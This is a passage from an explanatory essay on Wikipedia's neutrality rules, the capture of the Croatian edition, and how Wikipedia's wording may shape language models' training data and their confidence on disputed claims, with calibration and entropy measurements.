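The process Steinsson describes does not guarantee that the better-informed side will win. Steinsson suggests that the same process may explain how Trump's critics lost ground in the Republican Party, and how illiberal governments in Europe gained strength as dissatisfied citizens emigrated. Within Wikipedia, according to *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, a small group of administrators took over the Croatian edition between at least 2011 and 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. They reverted, blocked and banned editors who objected.

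This affected the wording of the article on Jasenovac, a camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a "concentration and extermination camp". Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, reported that this wording was part of a wider revision of the history of the former Yugoslavia.

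The same article gave equal weight to historians' accounts of how many people died there and to the much lower estimates of known Holocaust deniers. It therefore misled readers both by stating a false description as fact and by presenting a false balance on the death toll. These errors stayed in the article because the editors who might have corrected them had left.

*Governance Capture* draws on interviews with members of both communities to explain why this happened in Croatian and not in Serbian, a closely related language whose Wikipedia is of roughly similar size and faced similar threats. It points to three conditions: the Croatian edition was a valuable target, it was slow to open its administration to newcomers, and it relied on personal relationships more than formal procedures. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, describes another cause identified in a report that the Wikimedia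 Foundation commissioned. Separate Croatian and Serbian editions split off from a shared Serbo-Croatian one in 2003, which allowed editors to sort themselves by viewpoint and deprived each new edition of people who would have challenged its account. The report recommended that the Croatian community explore reuniting with the shared edition.

Editors had complained about the problem since about 2007, but the leading administrator kept his position until he was globally banned in November 2020. Smallbones reports that by June 2021, volunteers were rewriting the articles and some of those who had left were coming back. So for over a decade, an article's stability was not evidence that informed people accepted it.

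Most differences between editions are milder than this. An earlier comparison of articles on Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army killed thousands of Bosniaks in 1995, found that the Dutch edition focused on the "fall" of the town, the English edition called the killings a massacre, and the Bosnian edition called them genocide. Each edition's editors decide how to cover a subject, and only 126 of the more than 300 editions have a formal neutrality policy. The editions differ less on homeopathy. In excerpts collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks references to research, the English, German and Hungarian articles all call it pseudoscientific in their first sentence. When several editions agree, the wording is less likely to reflect the habits of one small group of editors, although the editions may still rely on the same sources.

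### Should an encyclopedia take sides?

Larry Sanger, who wrote much of the original neutrality policy, thinks Wikipedia has abandoned it. In his January 2002 draft, he told editors not to make an article "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Jimmy Wales, the other co-founder, was more relaxed about change. In 2006, he said that neutrality was a term of art and that "a community fills it with meaning over time".

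Sanger argues in *Revive the original neutrality policy* that the modern rule relies on a hidden judgement that editors have no neutral way to make. Editors must represent the significant views found in reliable sources, but informed people disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable. If editors first exclude the sources that one side trusts, the remaining sources may well agree, and an article that summarises them faithfully can still present a live dispute as settled. The example of the *New York Times* and the *New York Post* illustrates this process.

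Sanger's most useful example is the origin of COVID-19, because opinion about it has changed. According to him, for the first few years of the pandemic editors either kept out the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory or labelled it a conspiracy theory, although scientists were seriously discussing it by 2021. In June 2025, the article on the virus's origin still dismissed such explanations as "not supported by evidence". Sanger says that mainstream scientists now consider a leak highly plausible but unproven. If he is right, the editors treated a seriously debated theory as a fringe one, and the rules against false balance made the mistake harder to correct.

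Defenders of the modern rule reply that equal treatment isn't neutral either. Someone who reads "some say X, others say Y" will probably conclude that opinion is divided, which is false if almost every expert says X. Healthy Debate (2023), a Canadian website about health care, argues that fringe medical ideas have had more than enough attention, since researchers have repeatedly studied them and found them wrong. It adds that false balance may have led scientists to waste time and money on homeopathy. The article asks for a more accurate account of "the degree and nature of the scientific consensus". That supports telling readers how many experts agree, as the 2013 wording on homeopathy did, at least as much as leaving the opposition out.

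Sanger accepts that no encyclopedia can represent every view, because "there are many cranks in the world", so he too needs a way to decide whom to exclude. He objects that the rule against false balance ignores how widely the general population holds a view. Popularity is reasonable to consider in value disputes, such as where the Parthenon sculptures belong, but it is a poor guide to whether homeopathic remedies work, because a useless treatment can be popular.

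The Brier score, introduced earlier, measures how inaccurate readers' beliefs are under each policy when a question has a right answer. Suppose the mainstream view proves correct in 98 of 100 disputes with a fringe. A reader who trusts the firm wording and treats the mainstream view as certain scores 0.02, almost as good as the 0.0196 of a reader who is exactly 98% sure. A reader who takes "some say X, others say Y" to mean even odds scores 0.25, more than ten times worse. Now suppose that specialists are divided and the majority proves correct in only 60 of 100 disputes. The reader who is certain of the majority view scores 0.40, while the reader who assumes even odds scores 0.25, close to the 0.24 of a reader who is 60% sure.

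Sanger's policy would therefore seriously damage articles like those in Steinsson's sample but do little damage to articles on live expert disputes. Firm wording seriously damages articles on live disputes and does little damage to the others, so its harm depends largely on how often editors mistake a live dispute for a settled one.

In *Even Claude finds bias throughout Wikipedia*, Sanger (July 2026) tried to show that bias is common in Wikipedia articles. He describes asking Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, to choose ten "culture war" topics and find the two most clearly biased statements in the opening of each article. He then repeated the exercise with ten more topics. Claude wrote the list, and Sanger checked the quotations. Because Sanger asked for biased statements, the list can't show how common they are. Claude also checked five articles that it left out of the list,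 including those on gun control, cancel culture and critical race theory.

The quotations are more useful than the count. Some entries concern fringe science, where firm wording is easy to defend. The article on intelligent design calls it "a pseudoscientific argument for the existence of God". Others concern politics and values. White privilege "is the societal privilege that benefits white people", but political correctness "is a term used to describe" certain language and policies. This wording treats white privilege as a thing that exists and political correctness as a label that people use. Neither sentence contains an obvious factual error or would look especially biased by itself. Steinsson's categories would probably miss the difference, because it doesn't depend on whether supporters get space to reply.

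### What happens to "some say"

Wikipedia's style guidance discourages vague attributions such as "some people say" or "it is believed" because readers can't tell who holds the view, how many people hold it, or whether they know anything about the subject. "Some scholars believe that a single poet composed the *Iliad*", for example, would be true whether three scholars or three thousand believed it.

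An editor can fix that sentence in several ways. Attributing the view to the classicist Martin West may make a common opinion look like one man's theory. Describing how scholarly opinion is divided would be better, but the rule against original research requires a reliable source that has already done so. Deleting "some scholars believe" is much easier, and leaves "A single poet composed the *Iliad*". The guidance doesn't recommend this for disputed claims, but it does discourage the phrase, and a hurried editor can remove the doubt along with the vagueness.

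The rule against presenting facts as opinions also encourages firmer wording. An editor who considers a question settled can object to "some scholars believe" both because it presents a fact as an opinion and because it doesn't name the scholars. Words such as "probably" and "may" are less likely to conflict with the guidance on attribution, because they express doubt about the evidence without claiming that unnamed people hold a view.

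The homeopathy article changed in a similar way. In 2013, its opening included the phrase "homeopathy is considered a pseudoscience", without specifying who considered it one. Two years later, it read "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience". Removing the vague attribution put the claim in Wikipedia's own voice. This did little harm, because nearly all the scientists who had studied homeopathy did consider it a pseudoscience. The same edit to the sentence about the *Iliad* would present one side of a scholarly dispute as fact.

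Editors don't apply the guidance consistently. Sanger's list includes several openings from July 2026 that report serious accusations without saying who makes them. For example, trans-exclusionary radical feminism "has been linked to promotion of disinformation", and conversion therapy on minors "is considered to be a form of child abuse". These phrases express little doubt, though they look like hedges, and a reader will probably take them as reports of general agreement. The opening on critical race theory passed Claude's check because it attributes its claims with phrases such as "scholars of CRT view", so editors can evidently keep attributions in an opening even when the subject is bitterly disputed.

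## How much does Wikipedia weigh in training, and what does that do to a model's probabilities?

Wikipedia's wording can affect language models only if Wikipedia influences their training, either directly or through other text. Johnson and Lescak of the Wikimedia Foundation wrote in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022) that "many (perhaps all)" large language models had made extensive use of it. Some early models certainly had, including BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which took 76% of its training text from Wikipedia (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023). Wikipedia supplies only about 0.04% of a recent corpus whose developers published the full recipe. But developers have also used Wikipedia to choose which other web pages a model learns from, and that choice has affected far more text than Wikipedia's articles contain.

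### Wikipedia's share of the training text

Developers can give a source extra weight by repeating it during training, as OpenAI did with Wikipedia for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that English Wikipedia made up 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens available, or 0.6%, but 3% of the text the model trained on. The model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of the filtered web pages. OpenAI gave slightly more extra weight to pages that Reddit users had linked to, which rose from 4% of the available text to 22% of the training text.

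Two other well-known training mixes from that period also repeated Wikipedia. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an open corpus of the same name that includes Wikipedia three times. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's first LLaMA model was trained on about two and a half passes through Wikipedia in 20 languages.

The best source for more recent figures is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes the training data of its OLMo models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces the recipe for OLMo 2, and *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the recipe for its successor. Both count Wikipedia together with Wikibooks, a sister site for textbooks.

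| Model or corpus | Wikipedia text available | Share of all available text | Share of the training mix | Passes through Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 billion tokens | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |
| The Pile (2021) | 6.4 GiB | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 83 GB | 1.7% | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| OLMo 2 (2024) | 3.7 billion tokens | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 to 1.5 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 3.7 billion tokens | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

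Newer training mixes no longer give Wikipedia extra weight. Olmo 3 trained on about 20 times as much text as GPT-3 but only a quarter as much Wikipedia text, roughly 2.5 billion tokens against 10 billion. The Wikipedia and Wikibooks part of its mix includes 4.2 million of the 6.7 million documents available. *SwaFlow* (2026), which counts the same mix with a different tokenizer, also puts Wikipedia's share at 0.04%.

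Wikipedia's share of training data fell largely because Wikipedia is small. The English edition has fewer than four billion tokens, while training corpora have grown from hundreds of billions to trillions. To give Wikipedia the 4.5% share it had in LLaMA, Ai2 would have needed to repeat it about 72 times. Ai2 avoids repeating any source more than about four to seven times because further repetition adds little. Even seven passes would have brought Wikipedia to only 0.4% of the mix.

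In the end, Ai2 did not repeat Wikipedia at all. Its developers trained many tiny models on different data mixes and used the results to predict which mix would do best on a set of tests. The mix they chose kept Wikipedia at almost exactly its natural share of the data.

After the main run, Ai2 trains Olmo 3 in a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text. About 3% of that text, or 3 billion tokens, consists of questions and answers that a language model generated from Wikipedia articles. This is more than the main run included from the articles themselves, but it raises Wikipedia's share of the total to only about 0.09%. Ai2 prefers to save small, valuable sources for this stage, where they have more effect. The question-and-answer format may matter for contested claims, because a short answer to "Who composed the *Iliad*?" has less room than an article for hedges and attributions.

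These figures come from research models, and the makers of the most popular chatbots don't publish comparable recipes. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues named OpenAI and Google among the developers that had not documented how they assembled the data for prominent models. Anthropic has described the data for its Claude models only in broad categories. Even companies that let people download their models often keep the training data secret. *DataComp-LM* (2024) lists the training sets of Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen 2, Gemma and Phi-3 as closed. The *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) says that other developers' reports often omit the data sources and sampling weights, which are both needed to add a model to the table. A company could be repeating Wikipedia many times in its training data without outsiders knowing.

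### Copies on other websites

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its articles, and many websites do. Those copies can end up in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in these corpora. Johnson and Lescak note that Common Crawl also contains Wikipedia's own pages. If 200 websites carry the same article on the *Iliad*, a model could be trained on its wording 200 times, even though Wikipedia is listed as a tiny part of the training mix.

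Developers now remove most such copies. Ai2 started with 38.7 billion web documents and found that 67% were exact duplicates. It then removed near-duplicates, such as pages that differ only in their headers or footers, and cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one instance of each. These steps left 9.7 billion documents. The same process would probably reduce the 200 copies of the *Iliad* article to one or a few.

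Paraphrases are much harder to catch. Five hundred bytes is about 80 words, so the sentence "A single poet composed the *Iliad*" could appear on many quiz sites, travel blogs and student essays without triggering the last step. Some of those writers will have taken it from Wikipedia and others from a schoolbook, and it's often impossible to tell which from the text alone.

After removing duplicates, Ai2 repeated some of the remaining web pages. A classifier scored every page for quality, and pages in the top 5% for their subject could appear up to seven times. A high-scoring page that paraphrased a Wikipedia article could therefore have much more weight in training than the article itself, because Wikipedia articles appeared less than once on average.

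### Filters that look for text like Wikipedia's

Most web pages are advertisements, menus or spam, so developers need an automatic way to find the good ones. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish trusted text from random web pages. The trusted text came from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI then favoured web pages that the classifier scored as similar to the trusted text.

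*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, using 80 million words from each of the three trusted sources and 240 million from random web pages. The classifier correctly identified whether a text came from the trusted sources or the random pages about 92% of the time. Because it looks only at which words and short phrases a page contains, it cannot check whether the page is true.

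*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) reports that OpenAI's filter discarded about 98.7% of the web data. The remaining pages made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix, while Wikipedia itself made up 3%. Wikipedia was only one of three standards used to choose those pages, but through them it influenced far more of the mix than its own share.

LLaMA's developers relied on Wikipedia more heavily, using it to filter web pages in two ways. The first filter, as *Dolma* (2024) explains, used a simple language model to score how closely each page resembled Wikipedia's text. The second used a classifier to discard pages that didn't resemble those Wikipedia cites as references. Pages that passed these filters made up 67% of the training mix. Meta didn't publish the details, so *RedPajama* (2024) had to rebuild the second filter, extracting 38 million links from Wikipedia and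 downloading 300,000 of the linked pages as examples.

*Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes a copy of GPT-3 with the same imbalance. The model's 453 GB of training text included 12 GB of Wikipedia and 292 GB of web pages filtered to match Wikipedia's style.

LLaMA's two filters could affect contested claims in different ways. A filter based on Wikipedia's text favours its vocabulary and phrasing. A blog post that begins "I've never been convinced that Homer was one man" would probably score lower than a page that states the opposite in encyclopedic prose, even if the blogger were a classicist. A filter based on Wikipedia's references favours the kinds of publication that Wikipedia's editors trust. When editors stopped citing the *Daily Mail* for statements of fact, they also changed the examples such a filter would learn from.

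Neither filter necessarily makes a model more confident. Both sides of the dispute over the *Iliad* publish in academic journals, so a filter that keeps journal articles would keep both. A filter changes the balance between two sides only when one writes more like Wikipedia, or more like Wikipedia's sources, than the other. That is likely in disputes between experts and a fringe, where it would usually make the model more accurate. It is also likely in political disputes where one side's newspapers have a poor reputation among Wikipedia editors.

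Newer filters rely less on Wikipedia because other examples work better. *DataComp-LM* compares models trained on web pages selected by different filters. A model scored 35.7 on the main set of tests when the filter used Wikipedia as its example of good text, and 37.5 when it used a mixture of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, similar to GPT-3's. The best result, 41.0, came from a filter that selected text resembling answers to instructions and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations of difficult things.

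Ai2 adopted the same approach for Olmo 3 and added chatbot conversations to the examples. Developers have therefore partly replaced encyclopedia articles with helpful explanations as their standard of good writing. The new standard could also favour confident text, since people explaining things to a five-year-old rarely discuss scholarly disagreement.

### Web pages rewritten as encyclopedia articles

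Developers have also begun using language models to rewrite web pages before training on them. WRAP, a 2024 method, has a model paraphrase pages in several styles, including Wikipedia's. The chipmaker NVIDIA used a similar technique for part of Nemotron-CC, a large collection of web text. The French company Pleias went further by generating SYNTH, a set of artificial training texts, from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

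This material can spread widely because developers reuse each other's data. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of its model's 12.5 trillion training tokens came from NVIDIA's Nemotron releases, including later versions of Nemotron-CC. Those releases also contain code, mathematics and legal documents, so encyclopedic rewriting can account for only part of the 70%. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes another recent model, whose developers left out large pools of medium-quality pages and repeated their best text and their artificial text several times, giving artificial text the kind of extra weight that Wikipedia once had.

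Rewriting could make text read like an encyclopedia even if no Wikipedia editor worked on it. Suppose someone writes on a forum about the *Iliad*, "I think it was one poet, but my professor disagrees." A careless rewrite would present that person's guess as fact, stating that a single poet composed the poem, where a careful one would note that opinions differ. If most errors are of this kind, rewriting would remove hedges from far more text than Wikipedia contains.

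### Training without Wikipedia

The most direct way to measure Wikipedia's influence is to train a model without it. Longpre and colleagues grouped the sources of The Pile into nine categories. They trained one model on all nine and nine more models that each left out a different category, all with 1.5 billion parameters. They then trained each model to answer questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions.

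Leaving out Wikipedia, about 2% of the training text, made little difference. The average score fell by 0.3%, and the score on questions about Wikipedia's content fell by 1.3%. The score on those questions fell more when the researchers removed books (3.5%) or Common Crawl (3.2%). It fell by 2.7% even when they removed legal documents, which is hard to explain unless differences of this size are partly noise.

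The Pile's other sources cover many of the same subjects, and its web pages probably include copies of some Wikipedia articles. The extra training may also have hidden part of the loss, because it used Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia. So the experiment shows that a model can do without the official copy of Wikipedia, but not what would happen if the model had never seen any Wikipedia text.

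Another result suggests that Wikipedia may affect how a model writes more than what it knows. The model trained without Wikipedia was more likely to produce insulting or obscene text, by 4.2% on the researchers' combined score. If removing 2% of the training text can make a model ruder, it might also change how certain the model sounds. But the researchers didn't test confidence, and they trained only one model for each category.

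Longpre and colleagues also tested a filter that Google had used, which scores pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They used it in reverse, removing the 27% of pages in a web corpus that scored highest. The model's score on questions about Wikipedia's content fell by 5.0%, nearly four times the loss from removing Wikipedia itself. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different corpora and one removed far more text than the other. Still, it supports the idea that the web pages a filter selects can matter more than Wikipedia's own articles.

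Adding more Wikipedia text doesn't reliably help either. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) describes experiments with T5, a Google model trained mainly on web pages. Further training on Wikipedia had "virtually no effect" on its scores, although the correct answers to the test questions came from Wikipedia articles, and a version trained only on Wikipedia did much worse. Hiding names and dates in Wikipedia's sentences and training the model to fill them in did help. This suggests that the form of the training text can matter more than the amount, which is a reason to think Olmo 3's generated questions could matter.

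*DataComp-LM* may explain why developers stopped giving Wikipedia extra weight. In its experiments, replacing a third of the web text with a blend of Wikipedia, books, code, scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts improved results by 1.4 to 2.2 points when the web pages were poorly filtered, but lowered them by 1.2 points when the pages came from the best filter.

The main evidence on the other side is a comparison of languages. *Polyglot or Not?* (2023) measured how many facts LLaMA could recall in each language and how many of the tested subjects an average Wikipedia page in that language mentioned. The two were strongly correlated (0.78). But languages with a rich Wikipedia tend to have plenty of other text online too, so Wikipedia may not be the cause.

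### Why models match the frequencies in their text

Suppose a model keeps meeting passages that settle whether a single poet composed the *Iliad*, and nothing before the answer helps to predict which way each one will go. A share q of them answer yes, and the model gives "yes" a probability of p. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, its average loss is:

L(p) = −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest when p equals q. If the answer is "yes" in 70% of the passages, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61. A probability of 0.95 raises the average loss to 0.93, because the loss is very high on the other 30% of passages. A probability of 0.50 gives a loss of 0.69. Training therefore pushes the model's internal confidence towards 0.70, the frequency of "yes" in its training text.

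How often a claim appears in the training text may have little to do with the evidence for it. A blogger who repeats a claim in 50 posts counts for more than a specialist who examines it in one article. Many writers also take a side without meaning to. The phrase "Homer's *Iliad*" is common, and it suggests a single author even when the writer has no opinion about the question. A model could therefore match its training text perfectly and still be badly calibrated about who wrote the poem.

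To see how Wikipedia could change the frequency, suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages about a disputed claim. Writers assert A in 700 of them and B in the other 300. A filter keeps 60% of the A passages but only 30% of the B passages, because A's supporters write more like an encyclopedia. The Wikipedia copies in the table are extra passages that also pass the filter.

| Training text | Assert A | Assert B | Describe a dispute | Probability of A |
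|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 700 | 300 | 0 | 0.70 |
| With one Wikipedia article asserting A | 701 | 300 | 0 | 0.70 |
| With 200 copies of that article | 900 | 300 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Filtered, no copies | 420 | 90 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Filtered, with 200 copies | 620 | 90 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Unfiltered, with 200 copies of an article describing the dispute | 700 | 300 | 200 | 0.58 |
| Filtered, with 200 copies of an article describing the dispute | 420 | 90 | 200 | 0.59 |

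A single article makes almost no difference, and repeating it three times, as in The Pile, would raise the probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Two hundred copies raise it by five points. The filter raises it by twelve points without adding any text, and removing duplicates doesn't reverse that increase. If specialists were split evenly between A and B, the model would be overconfident even before the filter, and Wikipedia could increase that overconfidence mainly through copies and filters.

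The filter can also lower the probability of A. If B's supporters were the ones who wrote like an encyclopedia, and the filter kept 30% of the A passages and 60% of the B passages, the probability of A would fall to 0.54.

The article's wording matters once there are many copies. Without the filter, 200 copies that state A as fact give A a probability of 0.75. If the 200 copies describe a dispute instead, A gets 0.58, B gets 0.25, and statements that the matter is open get the remaining 0.17. Extra weight for Wikipedia should therefore make models more cautious if its editors follow their own policy and describe live disputes as disputes.

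This caution could disappear if a user insists on a yes-or-no answer. The articles describing the dispute favour neither side, so the ratio of A to B is still 700 to 300, and a model forced to choose would again give A a probability of 0.70. If each copy instead states both positions, with attribution, and each statement counts as a passage, there would be 900 passages for A and 500 for B, and A's probability would be 0.64.

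### Where simple counting fails

A model predicts each token from all the text before it, including the style of that text, so the probability it gives a claim can vary with context. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 passages read like encyclopedia entries, and 45 of those assert A. The model could then learn to give A a probability of 0.90 after encyclopedic text and about 0.69 elsewhere. Firm wording in a few articles could therefore have a large effect when a question reads like the start of an encyclopedia entry. Developers could make this distinction clearer to the model by attaching source addresses to the training text.

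A source's average share is also a poor guide to its importance for a particular claim. Thousands of websites discuss Homer, so Wikipedia's article is a tiny part of what a model learns about him. But Wikipedia's article on the title of Duke of Châtellerault might be one of only three or four passages about it in the corpus. If that article gives the wrong date, the corpus will contain few passages with the correct one.

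A model might also learn nothing from such a rare passage. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports experiments that mixed a small set of fact-filled texts into much more web text. Models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters could learn almost none of the facts until the set's share of the mix passed a threshold, and then learned many of them quickly. The models behind today's chatbots are far larger and can remember much rarer facts. But near such a threshold, doubling Wikipedia's weight could have a much greater effect than the frequency calculation predicts, and well below it the effect could be close to zero.

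## How sure are models about disputed claims, and how sure should they be?

Qwen, Alibaba's open language model, is badly overconfident about medicine. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that Qwen was more than 99% confident in its answers to 68.9% of the English test questions, but that only 65.6% of those answers were right. The researchers could measure this gap because every question had a known correct answer. Disputes such as who composed the *Iliad* have no known answer, so anyone who wants to call a model overconfident about them must first decide how confident it should be.

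### Choosing a target

One option is to wait. Researchers can record a model's confidence in a disputed claim today and work out its Brier score once new evidence settles the question. If the claim has a probability p of being true and the model states a confidence of c, its expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

Suppose the claim has an 80% chance of being true. The first part of the formula is then 0.160, which no model can avoid because the question is uncertain. A model that states 80% adds nothing to this. A model that states 97% adds 0.17², for a total of 0.189. A model that states 63% gets the same total, because being 17 points too cautious adds as much as being 17 points too sure.

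Researchers can learn very little from a single claim about which model is better. Four times out of five the claim is true, and the model that stated 97% scores better than the well-calibrated one, 0.001 against 0.04. The overconfident model scores worse only when the claim is false, 0.94 against 0.64. Researchers would need about 90 independent claims of this kind for the calibrated model's average lead to be twice its standard error. Many disputes also never end. New documents might settle the origin of COVID-19, but probably not the authorship of the *Iliad*.

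A survey of experts is quicker, but the share of experts who accept a claim is often a bad estimate of the probability that it's true. If 80% of classicists think that a single poet composed the *Iliad*, how sure a model should be depends on how many were surveyed and whether they judged independently. Suppose ten classicists judge the question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and the two answers were equally likely to begin with. If eight favour a single poet and two don't, the odds in favour are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. If 80 out of 100 such classicists favour a single poet, the odds are tens of billions to one. But if the eight in the group of ten all repeat what one teacher told them, and the other two repeat another teacher, the evidence is one opinion against one, and the probability is 50%.

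The share of experts who agree with a claim also doesn't show how sure each one is. If every classicist thought single authorship slightly more likely than not, a survey would find 100% agreement on a claim that none of them was confident about.

It's safer to treat the share of experts who accept a claim as the fact that the model should know. "Most classicists think a single poet composed the *Iliad*" is a claim about classicists, and a survey can check it. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) deals with a similar problem, because human judgement is the only standard for qualities such as a text's politeness. Models scored each text out of 100 and stated their confidence that the score was within a set margin, such as ten points, of the human rating. Across 14 such measures, GPT-5-mini's rankings of the texts were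 the closest to people's, but its calibration error was 0.466, which means that its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 47 percentage points on average. Researchers could ask models to estimate the share of classicists who believe in a single poet and score the answers in the same way, provided somebody had surveyed the classicists.

For disputes about values, a public poll can help check whether people's viewpoints are covered, but it is no guide to factual questions. The share of people who hold a view is also not the probability that the view is right. If 60% of people want the British Museum to return the Parthenon sculptures, that doesn't make it 60% likely that returning them is right.

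The remaining option is to check whether a model's wording hedges as much as it should. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the study of hedges to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that many statements are true only to a degree and that hedges can make them "fuzzier" or less so. Experts' own writing might supply a standard for how much to hedge. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to grade the claims in academic journals. Nearly all articles in most fields contained hedges, and claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. By this standard, a model should write more cautiously about Homer than about geometry. But academics hedge partly out of politeness and fear of reviewers, so a model that copied them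 exactly might still be badly calibrated.

| Target | Experts against a fringe (who wrote *Hamlet*) | Divided experts (who composed the *Iliad*) | Values (where the Parthenon sculptures belong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later resolution | Usually unnecessary, because the evidence is already strong | Best where new evidence is likely, but many disputes never end | Does not apply |
| Share of experts | A reasonable guide to confidence | Good for checking what a model says about experts, risky as a probability | Useful only for the factual parts |
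| Share of the public | Misleading | Misleading | Good for checking which views an answer includes |
| Appropriate hedging | Few hedges | Hedges, or an account of how experts divide | Attribution, since "probably" makes little sense |

Some errors in a model's confidence can be found without knowing how confident it should be. If a method of measuring confidence gives 90% to "a single poet composed the *Iliad*" and 90% to "several poets composed the *Iliad*", at least one figure is too high, whoever composed it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models for this kind of mistake. Confidence should stay the same when only the wording of an answer changes, and should usually change when the meaning does. Most methods gave stable confidence when answers were reworded, but had trouble distinguishing answers with different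 meanings. A method can have this fault and still have a low calibration error. In a simulation, a method that used only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer had an error of 0.01.

### Test questions from Wikipedia's reverts

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is the study that comes closest to connecting edit wars with models' confidence. It takes its disputed questions from the edit histories of articles on Wikipedia's own list of controversial issues, using edits that changed only one word and that the next edit reverted. For example, if an editor changes Homer's birthplace from Chios to Smyrna and somebody immediately changes it back, the question is "Where was Homer born?" and the two disputed answers are Chios and Smyrna.

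Many reverts don't reflect real disputes, so the researchers filtered them. They removed pairs of edits in which either editor was anonymous, since these pairs were more likely to involve vandalism. They also removed pairs of words that a language model rated as near-synonyms, with a similarity above 0.98. Another model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then wrote a question for each remaining pair, and the researchers dropped any question that contained its own answer.

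Finally, two people checked every question, and a third decided when they disagreed. The checkers could look things up. They rewrote poor questions and rejected those where the two answers meant the same thing, such as "Kanye" and "Ye", or where the dispute was plainly vandalism or misinformation. One rejected question was about which state's agency manages the Chernobyl exclusion zone, with "China" and "Ukraine" as the answers. This left 694 disputable questions.

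The checkers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, meaning they disagreed 56% as often as they would have by chance. Some of the disagreement may have been about whether a question needed rewriting, because the checkers had five options to choose from. Still, it suggests that even people who can see the edit find it hard to say whether a dispute is real.

For comparison, the researchers collected 2,500 questions about static facts, which nobody had edited in Wikidata, a database of facts and sister project of Wikipedia. They also collected 2,495 about temporal facts, such as who holds an office, which had been edited more than once. They put all the questions to Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2, three small models with about 7 billion parameters each.

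### Measuring how much the answers vary

A model that has learned conflicting answers to a question should give different answers when asked repeatedly. Simply counting different answers would be misleading, because "Chios" and "the island of Chios" mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a separate language model judges. If group g has a probability of p_g, the entropy is:

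H = −Σ p_g ln(p_g)

If a model outputs "Chios" every time, however it is worded, the entropy is 0. If it outputs "Chios" half the time and "Smyrna" the other half, the entropy is 0.69. Ten equally likely answers with different meanings would give an entropy of 2.30.

Marjanović and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, but their figures are much higher than 2.30 because they calculated entropy differently. They took the model's probability for the exact wording of each answer, added up the probabilities within each group, and averaged the negative logarithms across groups. Longer answers have lower probabilities, so a wordy model gets a higher figure even if all its answers agree. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of question within one model than for comparing models.

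| Kind of fact | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 17.71 | 11.49 | 10.43 |
| Temporal | 17.35 | 11.74 | 11.09 |
| Disputable | 18.97 | 12.42 | 10.40 |

In DYNAMICQA, Llama-2 and Mistral were less certain about disputable facts than static ones, by about 7% and 8% on this scale, but Qwen2 was not. The paper gives these averages without margins of error. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) cites DYNAMICQA as showing that models are more uncertain about disputable facts, but this was true of only two of the three models.

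The static questions are also an odd baseline because they come from a collection about mostly obscure subjects, and the models answered only 9% to 13% of them correctly. The models' answers probably varied because they were guessing. The disputable questions come from articles about famous controversies, which the models have likely read much more about. If so, that knowledge would have lowered the entropy while the dispute raised it, and the effect of the dispute could be larger than the table suggests. A fairer test would compare disputed and undisputed facts about equally famous subjects.

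High entropy can also come from answers other than the two that the editors disputed. A model that answered "Chios" half the time and "Smyrna" the other half would have learned both sides of the dispute, but one that answered "Athens", "Troy" and "Greece" might have the same entropy without having learned anything about it.

### Can a passage change the model's answer?

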